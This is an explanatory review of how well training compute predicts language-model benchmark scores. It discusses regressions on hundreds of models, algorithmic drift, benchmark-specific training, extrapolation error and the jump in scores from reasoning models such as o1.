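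Leaked questions could also have raised MATH scores. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of leakage on AIME 2025, a benchmark of problems from an American school mathematics competition held in February 2025. They predicted AIME scores from scores on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, then checked whether models released after the competition did better than predicted. Among 90 models, the newer ones did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.15). This is some evidence against large-scale leakage of the AIME problems, but it doesn't rule out leakage of the MATH problems, which were public before any of these models came out.

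The limit for a benchmark can move, so a forecaster has to keep updating it, but running thousands of models takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues developed a method that selects models across the whole range of compute, favoring those that would most reduce the uncertainty in the curve relative to their size. The selected models gave nearly the same limits as the complete set, with about 20% of the computation needed to evaluate every model. For GPQA and MuSR, 5% was enough.

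### No test on larger models

Zhang and colleagues compared older and newer models only where their ranges of compute overlapped. If the largest model in one period used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the largest in the next used 10²⁵, they left the larger model out of the test. This isolated the effect of time, so the three tests measure how stable the limits were over a few months, but not how well the curves extrapolate to more compute.

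The restriction matters most when developers use the limits as Zhang and colleagues intend, to decide how much compute they need for a target score. If the target is within the range that open models have already reached, the tests support using the limits for BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR for at least the next few months. For a model larger than any in the data, the limit depends on the sigmoid's estimated ceiling, which these tests did not check.

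Zhang and colleagues also fitted curves to leading models, many of them closed, with estimated compute of up to about 10²⁶ FLOP. A sigmoid fit these models about as well as a more flexible spline. On GPQA Diamond, a selection of the more difficult GPQA questions, the sigmoid had a pinball loss of 0.0054 and the spline 0.0053, and the results on MMLU and MMLU-Pro were similarly close. However, these losses were measured on the same models used to fit the curves. To test extrapolation, they would have needed to fit the curves only to models below a compute cutoff and predict the scores of those above it. They also found no sign that scores on the hardest MATH problems or on a mock version of AIME rose with compute among the leading models.

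## Why do models trained with equal compute score differently?

The limit on competition mathematics moved because newer models got higher scores from the same compute. A curve that uses only compute cannot represent this change because it leaves out better algorithms and training data, differences between developers, post-training, and how closely a model's training material resembles the test.

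These omissions cause two kinds of error, scatter and drift. Scatter is the spread of models from the same period around the curve. It makes single predictions less accurate, but not too high or too low on average. Drift is a shift of the whole curve over time. If all developers learn to get higher scores from the same compute, a curve fitted to older models will predict scores that are too low for most newer ones, even if the fit includes more old models.

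Differences between developers can cause both scatter and bias in the predictions. They cause only scatter when the older and newer models come from the same mix of developers. In Ruan and colleagues' test with a compute cutoff, the mix changed at the cutoff, so these differences also biased the predictions.

### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson tried to measure these influences separately. For *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, they collected MMLU-Pro scores and training compute for 809 models released between late 2022 and March 2025, and fitted

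ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the score, rescaled so that guessing gives 0. Each of the three release periods has its own value of δ, and each major developer has its own value of ν, with smaller developers grouped by size. The remainder, ε, is specific to each model. The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds and multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2.

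Compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, the developer 14%, and the release period about 7%. The other 47% is variation between individual models that none of the three predicts. Because these three predictors overlap, Mertens and colleagues added them to the regression in every possible order and averaged how much each one improved the fit.

Some of that 47% comes from how compute is counted in the data. Most of the models are fine-tuned variants, and 770 of them come from only 211 base models. Variants of the same base model have nearly the same compute figure, so compute can't explain why one scores higher than another. Among 122 models from ten major developers, compute explained a larger share of the variation, 45%.

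### Why compute matters more at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues also attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. This is the share of a single top model's performance, in log-odds, that they attribute to its compute in their regression. It is consistent with the 32%, which describes differences among all 809 models.

If one ordinary model has three times the compute of another, the regression predicts that it will score only 0.38 higher in log-odds. Two models from the same developer and period can easily differ by more than 1 in log-odds at equal compute, so the model with more compute will often score lower. Differences in compute are far larger at the frontier. Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, scored 30%, while GPT-4.5, the best of the last, had nearly 5,000 times the compute and scored 85%.

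| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | +2.5 |

By this calculation, compute alone would have produced more than the whole gain. However, OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, and the figure of 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP is an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai. If the true figure were a tenth of that and the slope stayed the same, compute's contribution would fall to 2.1 and the model's own effect would shrink to about −0.5. GPT-4.5 may therefore look inefficient partly because the compute estimate is too high.

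Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the website's estimates, which made DeepSeek-V3 the best model of the last period, with a score of 73%. Compute then contributed 1.5 to the gain. Their table lists the total gain as 2.5, but the two scores imply about 1.8. Compute still accounts for roughly 80% of the corrected total.

The regression was fitted to all 809 scores, and its coefficients include the effect of the last period, which no forecaster could have known in 2023. It therefore explains past scores but, unlike a backtest, gives no error for models outside the fit. It also excludes ten reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, because the data don't include the compute a model uses while answering. When Mertens and colleagues added these models, compute explained less of frontier progress but was still the largest factor.

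### From efficiency gains to score errors

The regression can still show how large the errors of an old curve would be. The effect of the last period, relative to the first, is 0.69 in log-odds, which doubles the odds of a right answer. Dividing by the slope gives the equivalent in compute:

M = 10^(δ/β) = 10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5

A developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match a model from the last period. If a curve fitted to the first period predicts a score of 50% for a model from the last period, the corrected prediction is about 67%. An M-fold efficiency gain adds 0.79 × log₁₀ M to the log-odds of the predicted score.

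| Efficiency gain since the fit | Old curve predicts 20% | Old curve predicts 50% | Old curve predicts 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 24% | 56% | 92% |
| 7.5 times | 33% | 67% | 95% |
| 10 times | 36% | 69% | 95% |
| 60 times | 50% | 80% | 97% |

The same drift causes much larger prediction errors in the middle of the curve than near the top. The percentages are on the rescaled measure. Because MMLU-Pro has ten answer options, an error of 17 points on this scale is about 15 points in ordinary scores.

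At the ten major developers, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th, after the regression controlled for developer and period. That is a gap of 1.27 in log-odds. If the curve predicts 50%, the less efficient model would score about 35% and the more efficient one about 65%, and one model in five would fall outside this range. If this scatter is roughly normal, its standard deviation is about 12 points in the middle of the curve. Together with a drift of 17 points, it would produce an RMSE of √(12² + 17²), or about 21 points, and two thirds of the squared error would come from drift.

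A single curve fitted to all developers has further errors because some developers use compute more efficiently than others. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used compute about 61 times as efficiently as small developers, and that DeepSeek used it 2.3 times as efficiently. With the same compute that would give a small developer's model a score of 50%, Microsoft's model would score 80% and DeepSeek's 57%. Part of Microsoft's lead may come from incomplete compute figures for its Phi models.

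The factor of 7.5 is much less certain than it looks. It changes a great deal with the choice of models:

| Models in the regression | Slope β | Effect of last period (standard error) | Implied compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 0.79 | 0.69 (0.13) | 7.5 |
| 122 from major developers | 0.89 | 0.31 (0.23) | 2.2 |
| The 61 of these with less compute | 1.10 | 0.26 (0.47) | 1.7 |
| The 61 with more compute | 0.47 | 0.80 (0.27) | 51 |

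The factor of 51 comes mostly from dividing by a small slope. Measured in scores, the drift is similar among large models, where 50% becomes 69%, and in the full sample, where it becomes 67%. The score errors are therefore more reliable for forecasting than the compute factors.

The flatter slope for large models could cause an error in the opposite direction. From a score of 50%, ten times the compute raises the score to 75% with the slope for small models, but only to 61% with the slope for large ones. A curve fitted to small models could therefore overestimate the gain from extra compute and underestimate the gain from better methods, and the two errors might cancel out. However, the slope for large models may be flatter partly because outsiders have to guess the compute of large closed models, and random errors in compute flatten a fitted line.

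### How fast the curve moves

In the full sample, the effect was 0.70 for the second period and 0.69 for the third, so all the measured improvement came between the first two periods, around late 2023. A factor of 7.5 over the 1.6 years between the midpoints of the first and last periods averages about 3.5 times a year.

Other estimates are mostly higher. Ho and colleagues looked for models that matched an earlier model's capability with less compute. They found that the compute required fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of around 10, but they call the method "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets either 16 or 60 from the same kind of data, depending on how it averages the trends. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess, including post-training, of about 10 times a year, with an 80%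 interval from 2 to 50. With the slope of 0.79, that interval should raise a prediction of 50% to between 56% and 79% after one year.

Forecasters can't simply correct an old curve by one of these rates, because the estimates disagree too much and rest on doubtful assumptions. Epoch AI notes that one common method treats all laboratories as equally efficient at any time, and that dropping this assumption might make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower. The estimates also mostly leave out improvements in post-training, for which there is little public compute data.

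Much of the drift probably comes from better data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tested a method that selects pre-training text for its similarity to benchmarks. The method matched existing selection methods with between a half and about a third of the compute, and on one text collection it needed 21% of the compute that unfiltered data required. Selecting text for a single benchmark often lowered scores on others, so part of the gain was specific to the target benchmark. Another source of drift is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute.

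Better algorithms may also change the slope of the curve. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM network. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern also holds for large models, an old curve will underpredict newer models' scores by more as compute grows. Mertens and colleagues estimated that the slope was 0.16 higher in the last period than in the first, but the standard error was 0.19, so the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the slope changed. Near the middle of the curve, a real increase of 0.16 would add about 4 points to the prediction error for each tenfold increase in compute.

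### Training on the test task

A model can improve on a benchmark by practising that kind of question, even if it never sees the benchmark itself. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, argued that this explained most of the apparent progress at equal compute between older models and those of late 2023 and early 2024. They tested 56 base models and fitted

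A = r + α max(0, log C − c) + θN

A is the accuracy, r is the score from guessing, and c is the point at which scores begin to rise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ measures the difference in accuracy between newer and older models at equal compute. That date is the cutoff because developers' reports then began to describe adding instructions and answers to the pre-training text, or choosing data by its effect on benchmark scores. At equal compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

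Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same test-related data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing on MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples before GSM8K. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones little, so the two groups no longer differed significantly. Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 also followed much the same trend after fine-tuning. The very different slopes that Ruan and colleagues found for these families may therefore partly reflect how much test-related data each had already been trained on.

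Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, fine-tuning only the older models produced a gap like the original one. In the other, the gap depended on the question format. On ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no significant advantage when the test compared the probabilities a model assigned to each answer, but they had a large one when the same questions were presented as lettered multiple choice. On MMLU, which normally uses letters, the opposite change removed the advantage. Practice with lettered questions would explain this pattern, but memorised test questions would not easily explain it.

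The most useful result for forecasters is that fine-tuning the older models on 64,000 examples made their MMLU scores fit compute more closely. A straight line in log compute explained 63% of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 95% after. Much of the scatter, as well as the drift, had come from differences in how much the models had been trained for the task.

### Does equal practice restore a single curve?

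In the same study, the correction worked less well on newer benchmarks. It removed the gap on GPQA and MuSR and cut it by 40% on BIG-Bench Hard, but by only 33% on the hardest MATH problems and 19% on MMLU-Pro. The remaining gap was significant on the last two. This may be partly because the practice questions mostly had four options, while MMLU-Pro has ten. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the gap after fine-tuning fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. Still, practice probably doesn't explain all the drift that Mertens and colleagues measured on this benchmark.

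*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) applied the same idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning each model separately for each benchmark. On average, two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before fine-tuning and about 88% after. The share of variation explained by the first principal component (PC-1) rose from 70% to 86%, and PC-1 increased with pre-training compute across five model families.

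This is good evidence that equal practice brings models closer to a common curve. It doesn't show how accurately that curve would predict a later model, because Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt plot PC-1 against compute without testing a forecast. They used no model with more than 14 billion parameters, and they left out six benchmarks with anomalies during fine-tuning, such as a failure to improve more than a fifth of the models. Leaving out those benchmarks may make the correction look more dependable than it is.

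Another weakness is that scores can depend on the choice of practice material. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small model on different sets of 1,000 reasoning examples, and its MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points. They therefore developed a method that needs only one solved example. The model then practises on the benchmark's questions without seeing the answers, and is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts.

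They applied it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. All started from the same pre-trained model, so their pre-training compute was equal, but the fine-tuned versions' published scores averaged 27 points higher than the base model's. That gap almost disappeared after every model had practised, though the version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, kept a consistent lead.

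When forecasters fit a curve to scores from models given equal training for a benchmark, the curve estimates how well a model could do after such training. Published scores depend on how much of that training the developer has already done, so predicting them also requires predicting how developers will prepare their next models.

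## How far ahead in compute did the predictions stay reliable?

Even if developers never changed their methods, a curve fitted to small models could still be inaccurate for much larger ones. The tests described so far extrapolated by anywhere from zero to about three orders of magnitude in compute, so their errors are not directly comparable. This distance is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the predicted model's compute to that of the largest model in the fit.

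### The gaps in the tests on public models

With C ≈ 6ND, and PaLM's size and data from *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, the largest GPT-3 model and PaLM come out at

GPT-3: 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3.0 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

PaLM: 6 × (5.4 × 10¹¹) × (7.8 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

PaLM therefore used 8.0 times as much compute, a gap of 0.9 orders of magnitude. GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, used 7.9 times as much as PaLM, another gap of 0.9. If that estimate is off by up to a factor of two, the gap could be between 0.6 and 1.2.

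The largest gap in compute is between the models used to fit the formulas and Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta puts at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ruan and colleagues published the formulas from their main tests in May 2024. Those tests fitted only models up to Llama-2-7B, at 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, and up to a quarter of that for the two arithmetic tasks. Llama 3.1 405B used about 450 times as much compute as the first cutoff and 1,800 times as much as the second, or 2.7 and 3.3 orders of magnitude more.

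| Models predicted | Predictor | Gap in compute (orders of magnitude) | Gap in time | Benchmarks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | Estimated loss | 0.9 | 2 years | More than 20 | Average on trend |
| GPT-4 | Estimated loss | 0.9 | 1 year | 4 | Average on trend or slightly below |
| Models above Llama-2-7B | Compute | Up to 1.9 | None | 2 | RMSE of 11 and 14 points |
| Models above a quarter of Llama-2-7B | Compute | Up to 2.5 | None | 2 (arithmetic) | RMSE of 25 and 35 points |
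| Llama 3.1 405B | Capability factors | 2.7 or 3.3 | 2 months | 4 | Reported as accurate |
| Newer open models (upper limits) | Compute | 0 | 3 months | 6 | Limits held on 4 |

The last row has a zero because Zhang and colleagues tested their limits only where the older and newer models overlapped in compute.

Few of the test models in the third row were near its maximum compute gap of almost two orders of magnitude. By a count from Ruan and colleagues' list, the median test model had about four times the compute of Llama-2-7B, a gap of 0.6 orders of magnitude, and only Falcon-180B and Llama 3 70B had gaps above 1.2. The errors of 11 and 14 points therefore arose mostly over small gaps, and the changed mix of model families probably explains more of the error than the compute gap does.

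The figures of 2.7 and 3.3 for Llama 3.1 405B overstate how impressive the result is. The forecast started from the finished model's benchmark scores, and the models in the fit were already fairly strong on some of those benchmarks. For example, Phi-2, with 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, scored 58% on MMLU. The forecast for three-digit subtraction, one of the four tasks, was also nearly impossible to get wrong, because the published formula gives 99.9% for a model as capable as Llama-2-70B and so predicts an almost perfect score for any stronger model. Unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian were better tests, because the formulas give a model of that level only 44% and 16%.

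Ruan and colleagues also tested how low the cutoff could be. On three tasks they moved it to 2.5 × 10²², 8.4 × 10²² and 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the factors still gave reasonable predictions, including for Llama 3.1 405B. The lowest of these cutoffs is 3.7 orders of magnitude below that model's training compute. But they chose a cutoff for each task when they already had the scores, and a forecaster would not have known which tasks allowed a low one.

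### Two orders of magnitude within one family

Isolating the effect of distance in compute requires models that differ in compute and little else. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) used the Pythia family, eight models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. They took up to eight checkpoints (copies saved during training) per model, covering about five orders of magnitude of compute.

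Each model tried to solve 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH. The score was pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over the problems. They fitted

−ln(pass-at-k) = E₀ + C₀/C^α

with separate constants for each k. E₀ is the part that no amount of compute would remove.

They backtested the formula on one target, the 12-billion-parameter model after all 300 billion tokens, at 2.16 × 10²² FLOP. They fitted the formula only to checkpoints below a compute cap, predicted the target's score, then raised the cap and repeated. On GSM8K, the error was large and the fitted constants were unstable when the fit contained only very small models. As the cap rose, the error fell, then levelled off. With one or 100 attempts per problem, this happened once the largest model in the fit was within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. With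 10,000 attempts, it had to be within about 1.5 orders of magnitude.

The remaining error for one or 100 attempts was about 10% of the logarithm of the score. If the true pass rate were 50%, the forecast would be between about 47% and 54%. If it were 2%, the forecast would be between 1.4% and 3.0%. That is close in percentage points but a poor guide to how many more problems the model can solve.

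A formula can pass this test and still be badly wrong further out. For a single attempt at GSM8K, the fitted E₀ is about 2, which implies a maximum pass rate of e⁻², or 14%, at any amount of compute. Much larger models with better training now solve nearly all these problems. The fit was useful at two orders of magnitude more compute because the target model's pass rate was still too far below the false maximum for the error to matter.

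Schaeffer and colleagues also tried splitting compute into parameters and tokens, which fit the smaller models more closely but hardly improved the forecast of the target. They then tried predicting from the probability that a model assigns to a benchmark's worked solutions. The fitted constants were stable from about five orders of magnitude away, but the forecasts were again about equally accurate. This probability, like a capability factor, cannot be measured until the model exists.

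The figure of two orders of magnitude does not hold for every benchmark. On MATH, the exponent α in the compute formula settled about three orders of magnitude before the target. The test also covered only one model family and one target, which used about a fifteenth of GPT-3's compute. Still, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2025) supports the broader pattern. It estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws from 485 models and found that, other things being equal, predictions are generally most accurate when they come from models similar in size to the target.

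### Many benchmarks do not scale regularly

Scores on GSM8K and MATH at least improved steadily across the Pythia models, but scores on many other tasks are less regular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing results on 46 tasks and found that only 18 (39%) had scores that followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the model's loss. On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose suddenly.

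The 39% figure somewhat understates how well the S-shaped curves in the tests above can fit, because Lourie and colleagues counted a sudden rise as irregular even where a sigmoid described it better than a line. A forecaster using a sigmoid might have fitted a few more tasks. But fitting a sudden rise afterwards is much easier than predicting it, and a sigmoid that rises with compute cannot describe a task on which better models score worse.

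Scores on the same benchmark can also follow different trends in different experiments. Lourie and colleagues compared two sets of models on ten shared tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in one set and followed a clean trend in the other, perhaps partly because one version of the test had fewer answer options. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one set showed no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. The set with a wider range showed a trend more clearly. A forecaster with only the narrow set might have given up on a predictable benchmark or extrapolated from scores that were mostly noise.

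### Why the error grows with distance

Even when a benchmark does follow a sigmoid, a small error in the slope grows with every order of magnitude. For a straight line fitted to log-odds, the standard error of the predicted point on the line is

s √(1/n + (x − x̄)²/S)

Here s is the scatter of the models around the line, n is the number of models in the fit, x is the logarithm of the target's compute, x̄ is the average log compute of the fitted models, and S is the sum of their squared distances from x̄. Only the second term grows as x moves away from x̄.

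This example uses ten hypothetical models spread evenly over two orders of magnitude of compute, with a scatter of 0.5 in log-odds, which is roughly what Mertens and colleagues' regression implied for major developers. The table shows one standard error either side of the forecast.

| Distance beyond the largest model | Standard error in log-odds | Range if the forecast is 50% | Range if the forecast is 95% |
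|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 43–57% | 93–96% |
| 1 order of magnitude | 0.52 | 37–63% | 92–97% |
| 2 orders of magnitude | 0.76 | 32–68% | 90–98% |
| 3 orders of magnitude | 1.00 | 27–73% | 87–98% |

These ranges assume that the sigmoid is exactly right and ignore how far the new model might fall from the curve, so real errors would be larger. At two orders of magnitude more compute, the same uncertainty in the line gives a range of 36 points in the middle of the curve but only 8 near the top.

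The calculation is too optimistic when all the models in the fit are below the steep part of the curve, because their correct answers are mostly lucky guesses and their scores barely determine the slope. Suppose two models, a factor of ten apart in compute, have true accuracies of 26.5% and 29.5% on a benchmark of 1,000 four-option questions. After rescaling so that guessing earns 0, these become 2% and 6%. The sigmoid through both points predicts an accuracy of 54% for a model with 100 times the compute of the larger one. But each measured score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the first score is 1.4 points too high and the second 1.4 points too low, the forecast drops below 30%. If the errors are reversed, it rises to almost 100%.

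More models would narrow that range, but only if some of them score clearly above chance. Ruan and colleagues had to raise the compute cutoff to get enough such models for GPQA and MATH, which are harder than their original tasks. Raising the cutoff shortens the extrapolation on difficult benchmarks that current models have barely begun to solve, which is where a forecaster would most like a long one.

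When scores are near the top of a benchmark's range, predictions depend less on the slope and more on the assumed maximum. If two models a factor of ten apart in compute score 80% and 86%, a sigmoid with a maximum of 100% predicts 93.5% at 100 times the larger model's compute. With a maximum of 90%, it predicts 89.4%. Both curves pass through the two observed scores, so those scores can't be used to tell which maximum is right. Finnveden's GPT-4 comparison used guessed maximums, so it could have had this kind of error.

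A curve is easiest to extrapolate when the fitted models already cover part of its steep section and the target model doesn't use much more compute than they do. The risk depends on the starting position on the curve as well as the distance, because extrapolating one order of magnitude from near-chance scores can be riskier than extrapolating two from the middle of the curve.

### Why multiple-choice accuracy is harder to predict than loss

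Loss usually falls smoothly as compute grows, but accuracy is harder to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the reasons for this difference, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

To mark such a question, the testing software often works from the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible answers:

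1. It finds the probability of each answer among all the text the model could have produced.
2. It discards everything except the listed answers and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.
3. It takes the most probable answer as the model's choice and marks it right or wrong.

The first step concerns each answer separately, and the probability of the correct one tends to rise steadily with compute. The later steps also depend on the wrong answers. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 40% and each of three wrong answers 20% gets the question right. If it instead gives one wrong answer 50%, it gets the question wrong, even though the correct answer still has a probability of 40%.

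For each question in the harder part of ARC, the researchers measured how strongly models' results correlated with their compute. When the result was the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, the correlation was above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. Rescaling the probabilities over the listed answers lowered that share to about 40%, and marking answers right or wrong lowered it further. The Brier score, which gives partial credit based on the probabilities, did not restore the correlation, because it also depends on the wrong answers.

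These correlations are for single questions. Averaging over a benchmark removes much of the noise, but the paper argues that it can't remove all of it. When probability moves from one wrong answer to another, the effect on accuracy depends on whether either was close in probability to the correct answer, so the changes do not simply cancel out. The paper did not test how much modelling the wrong answers too would improve forecasts. The explanation also does not cover GSM8K or other benchmarks on which models write out their own answers.

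Some forecasters first predict a model's loss, then use the loss to predict its benchmark score. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* because the usual power laws for loss did not describe task scores accurately. The two-step method works best within one laboratory. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites evidence that models with the same loss have the same capability, even if their designs and sizes differ, provided that they were trained on the same data. Public models from different developers rarely share training data.

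### Distance in compute and distance in time

Extrapolating to more compute makes larger errors likely in both directions, while the passage of time mostly makes an old curve's predictions too low. Mertens and colleagues' regression implies that better methods have the same effect as multiplying compute by an average of 3.5 each year. Over two years, that is a factor of 12, or 1.1 orders of magnitude, which is more than the gap in compute between GPT-3 and PaLM.

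PaLM's average score was nevertheless on trend. Perhaps methods improved little between 2020 and 2022, or perhaps they did improve but the curve overestimated the gain from compute, and the two errors cancelled out. One comparison cannot separate these explanations. The Pythia test isolates the effect of compute and Zhang and colleagues' tests isolate the effect of time, but good results in both would not guarantee a good forecast for a model that is much larger and two years newer.

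For models released before September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, the evidence supports forecasts from compute alone over about one order of magnitude, and only for averages over several benchmarks. Even that conclusion rests mainly on PaLM and GPT-4, and on curves that accounted for how developers divided compute between parameters and data. For single tasks across many developers, forecasts from compute alone missed by 11 points or more, even though most of the models in the two non-arithmetic tests were within one order of magnitude. A developer who keeps the same data and methods can probably forecast further ahead, perhaps two orders of magnitude, if the smaller models' scores have already begun to rise.

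## What did reasoning models do to compute-based predictions?

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, scored far higher than a forecaster would have expected from its training compute. The company released an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. It had used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, to train the model to work through a long chain of thought before answering. The table compares o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, using scores from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024).

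| Benchmark | GPT-4o | o1 | Growth in the odds of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 74.4% | 28 times |
| MATH | 60.3% | 94.8% | 12 times |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 77.3% | 3.3 times |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 90.8% | 1.3 times |

According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary models they were built on. Given the slope that Mertens and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro, 20% more compute should multiply the odds of a right answer by about 1.06.

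OpenAI also found that o1's AIME score rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. Thinking time creates a new problem for a compute curve, because a reasoning model has a range of scores at the same training compute, depending on how long it may think. Ordinary algorithmic progress gives a new model a higher score than an old one with the same compute, but each model still has one score. The o1 scores in the table come from the longest setting.

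### Slopes that left o1 out

Epoch AI also measured how accuracy rises with training compute across models from many developers. On GPQA Diamond, most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP scored no better than chance, and some scored worse because they failed to follow the answer format. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, the hardest MATH problems, it rose by about 17 points, but with much more scatter. GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, scored 21% on these problems, while Qwen2.5-72B, released 15 months later, scored 58% with about a third as much compute.

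These slopes describe past models and don't come from a backtest. The fits also exclude many of the best models, including o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimate for them. If o1 did use 20% more compute than GPT-4o, the slope would predict a gain of about 1 point on GPQA Diamond, but OpenAI reported a gain of 27 points. Leaving o1 out made the trend look more regular than it was. The data did include DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with known training compute, and it scored higher than older models with the same compute.

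### Measuring the break in units of compute

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much extra pre-training would have produced the same improvement as reasoning. It calculated this quantity, the compute-equivalent gain, in four steps.

1. Fit a sigmoid to the scores of one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, as a function of pre-training compute.
2. Pair a reasoning model with the ordinary model from which its developer probably made it.
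3. Find the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
4. Divide that figure by the ordinary model's compute.

With the sigmoid y = σ(a + b log₁₀ C), the third and fourth steps are

log₁₀ C* = [ln(y/(1 − y)) − a]/b

compute-equivalent gain = C*/C_base

where y is the reasoning model's score. In the invented example at the start, the curve gave 54% at 10²⁴ FLOP and 71% at 10²⁵. If a developer taught the model with 10²⁴ FLOP to reason and it then scored 71%, the gain would be about 10.

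Epoch AI got a gain of about 9 when it compared o1 with GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. It repeated the calculation with other OpenAI reasoning models and on two other benchmarks, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for the AIME competition. Those gains were on the order of 10. It also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the assumption that the newer model was the older one with some reasoning training. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

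Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could separate the gain from training from the gain from longer thinking. The two contributed about equally. If the total gain is a factor of 10 and the two effects multiply, each is a factor of about 3. The separation is imperfect because, even without extended thinking, the newer model wrote two to three times as much as the older one.

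These figures are very uncertain, as Epoch AI stresses. The curves are fitted to few models, and a small difference in one score can change the result a lot. In the invented example, lowering the smallest model's score from 20% to 17% makes the curve steeper and cuts the gain from about 10 to about 4. Epoch AI could not fit a good curve for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok. The pairs are also partly guesses, since OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training compute, so the denominator is an estimate too.

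The factor of 9 may well be too low. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a gain of 27 points would take about 170 times as much compute. A factor of 9 implies that OpenAI's own models improved much faster, by roughly 28 points per tenfold increase. But OpenAI was also improving its methods from one GPT model to the next, and in a curve through those models, that progress appears as an effect of compute. Epoch AI acknowledges that this could make the gain from reasoning look too small.

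The range matters more to a forecaster than the central value. With the slope from MMLU-Pro, a gain between 1 and 100 would change a prediction of 50% to anywhere from 50% to 83%.

### Why one correction factor isn't enough

Reasoning helps more on some benchmarks than on others, so a forecaster can't keep the old curve and multiply every reasoning model's compute by a single factor, such as 10. With the longest thinking setting that Epoch AI tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute-equivalent gain was four times as large on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond.

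Epoch AI also compared the average scores of reasoning and ordinary models on all the benchmarks for which it had pairs. Reasoning models scored practically no better on about 10% of the benchmarks, and more than 5 points better on most of the others. They were hardly better at GeoBench, which involves identifying where a photograph was taken, or at a test of creative fiction.

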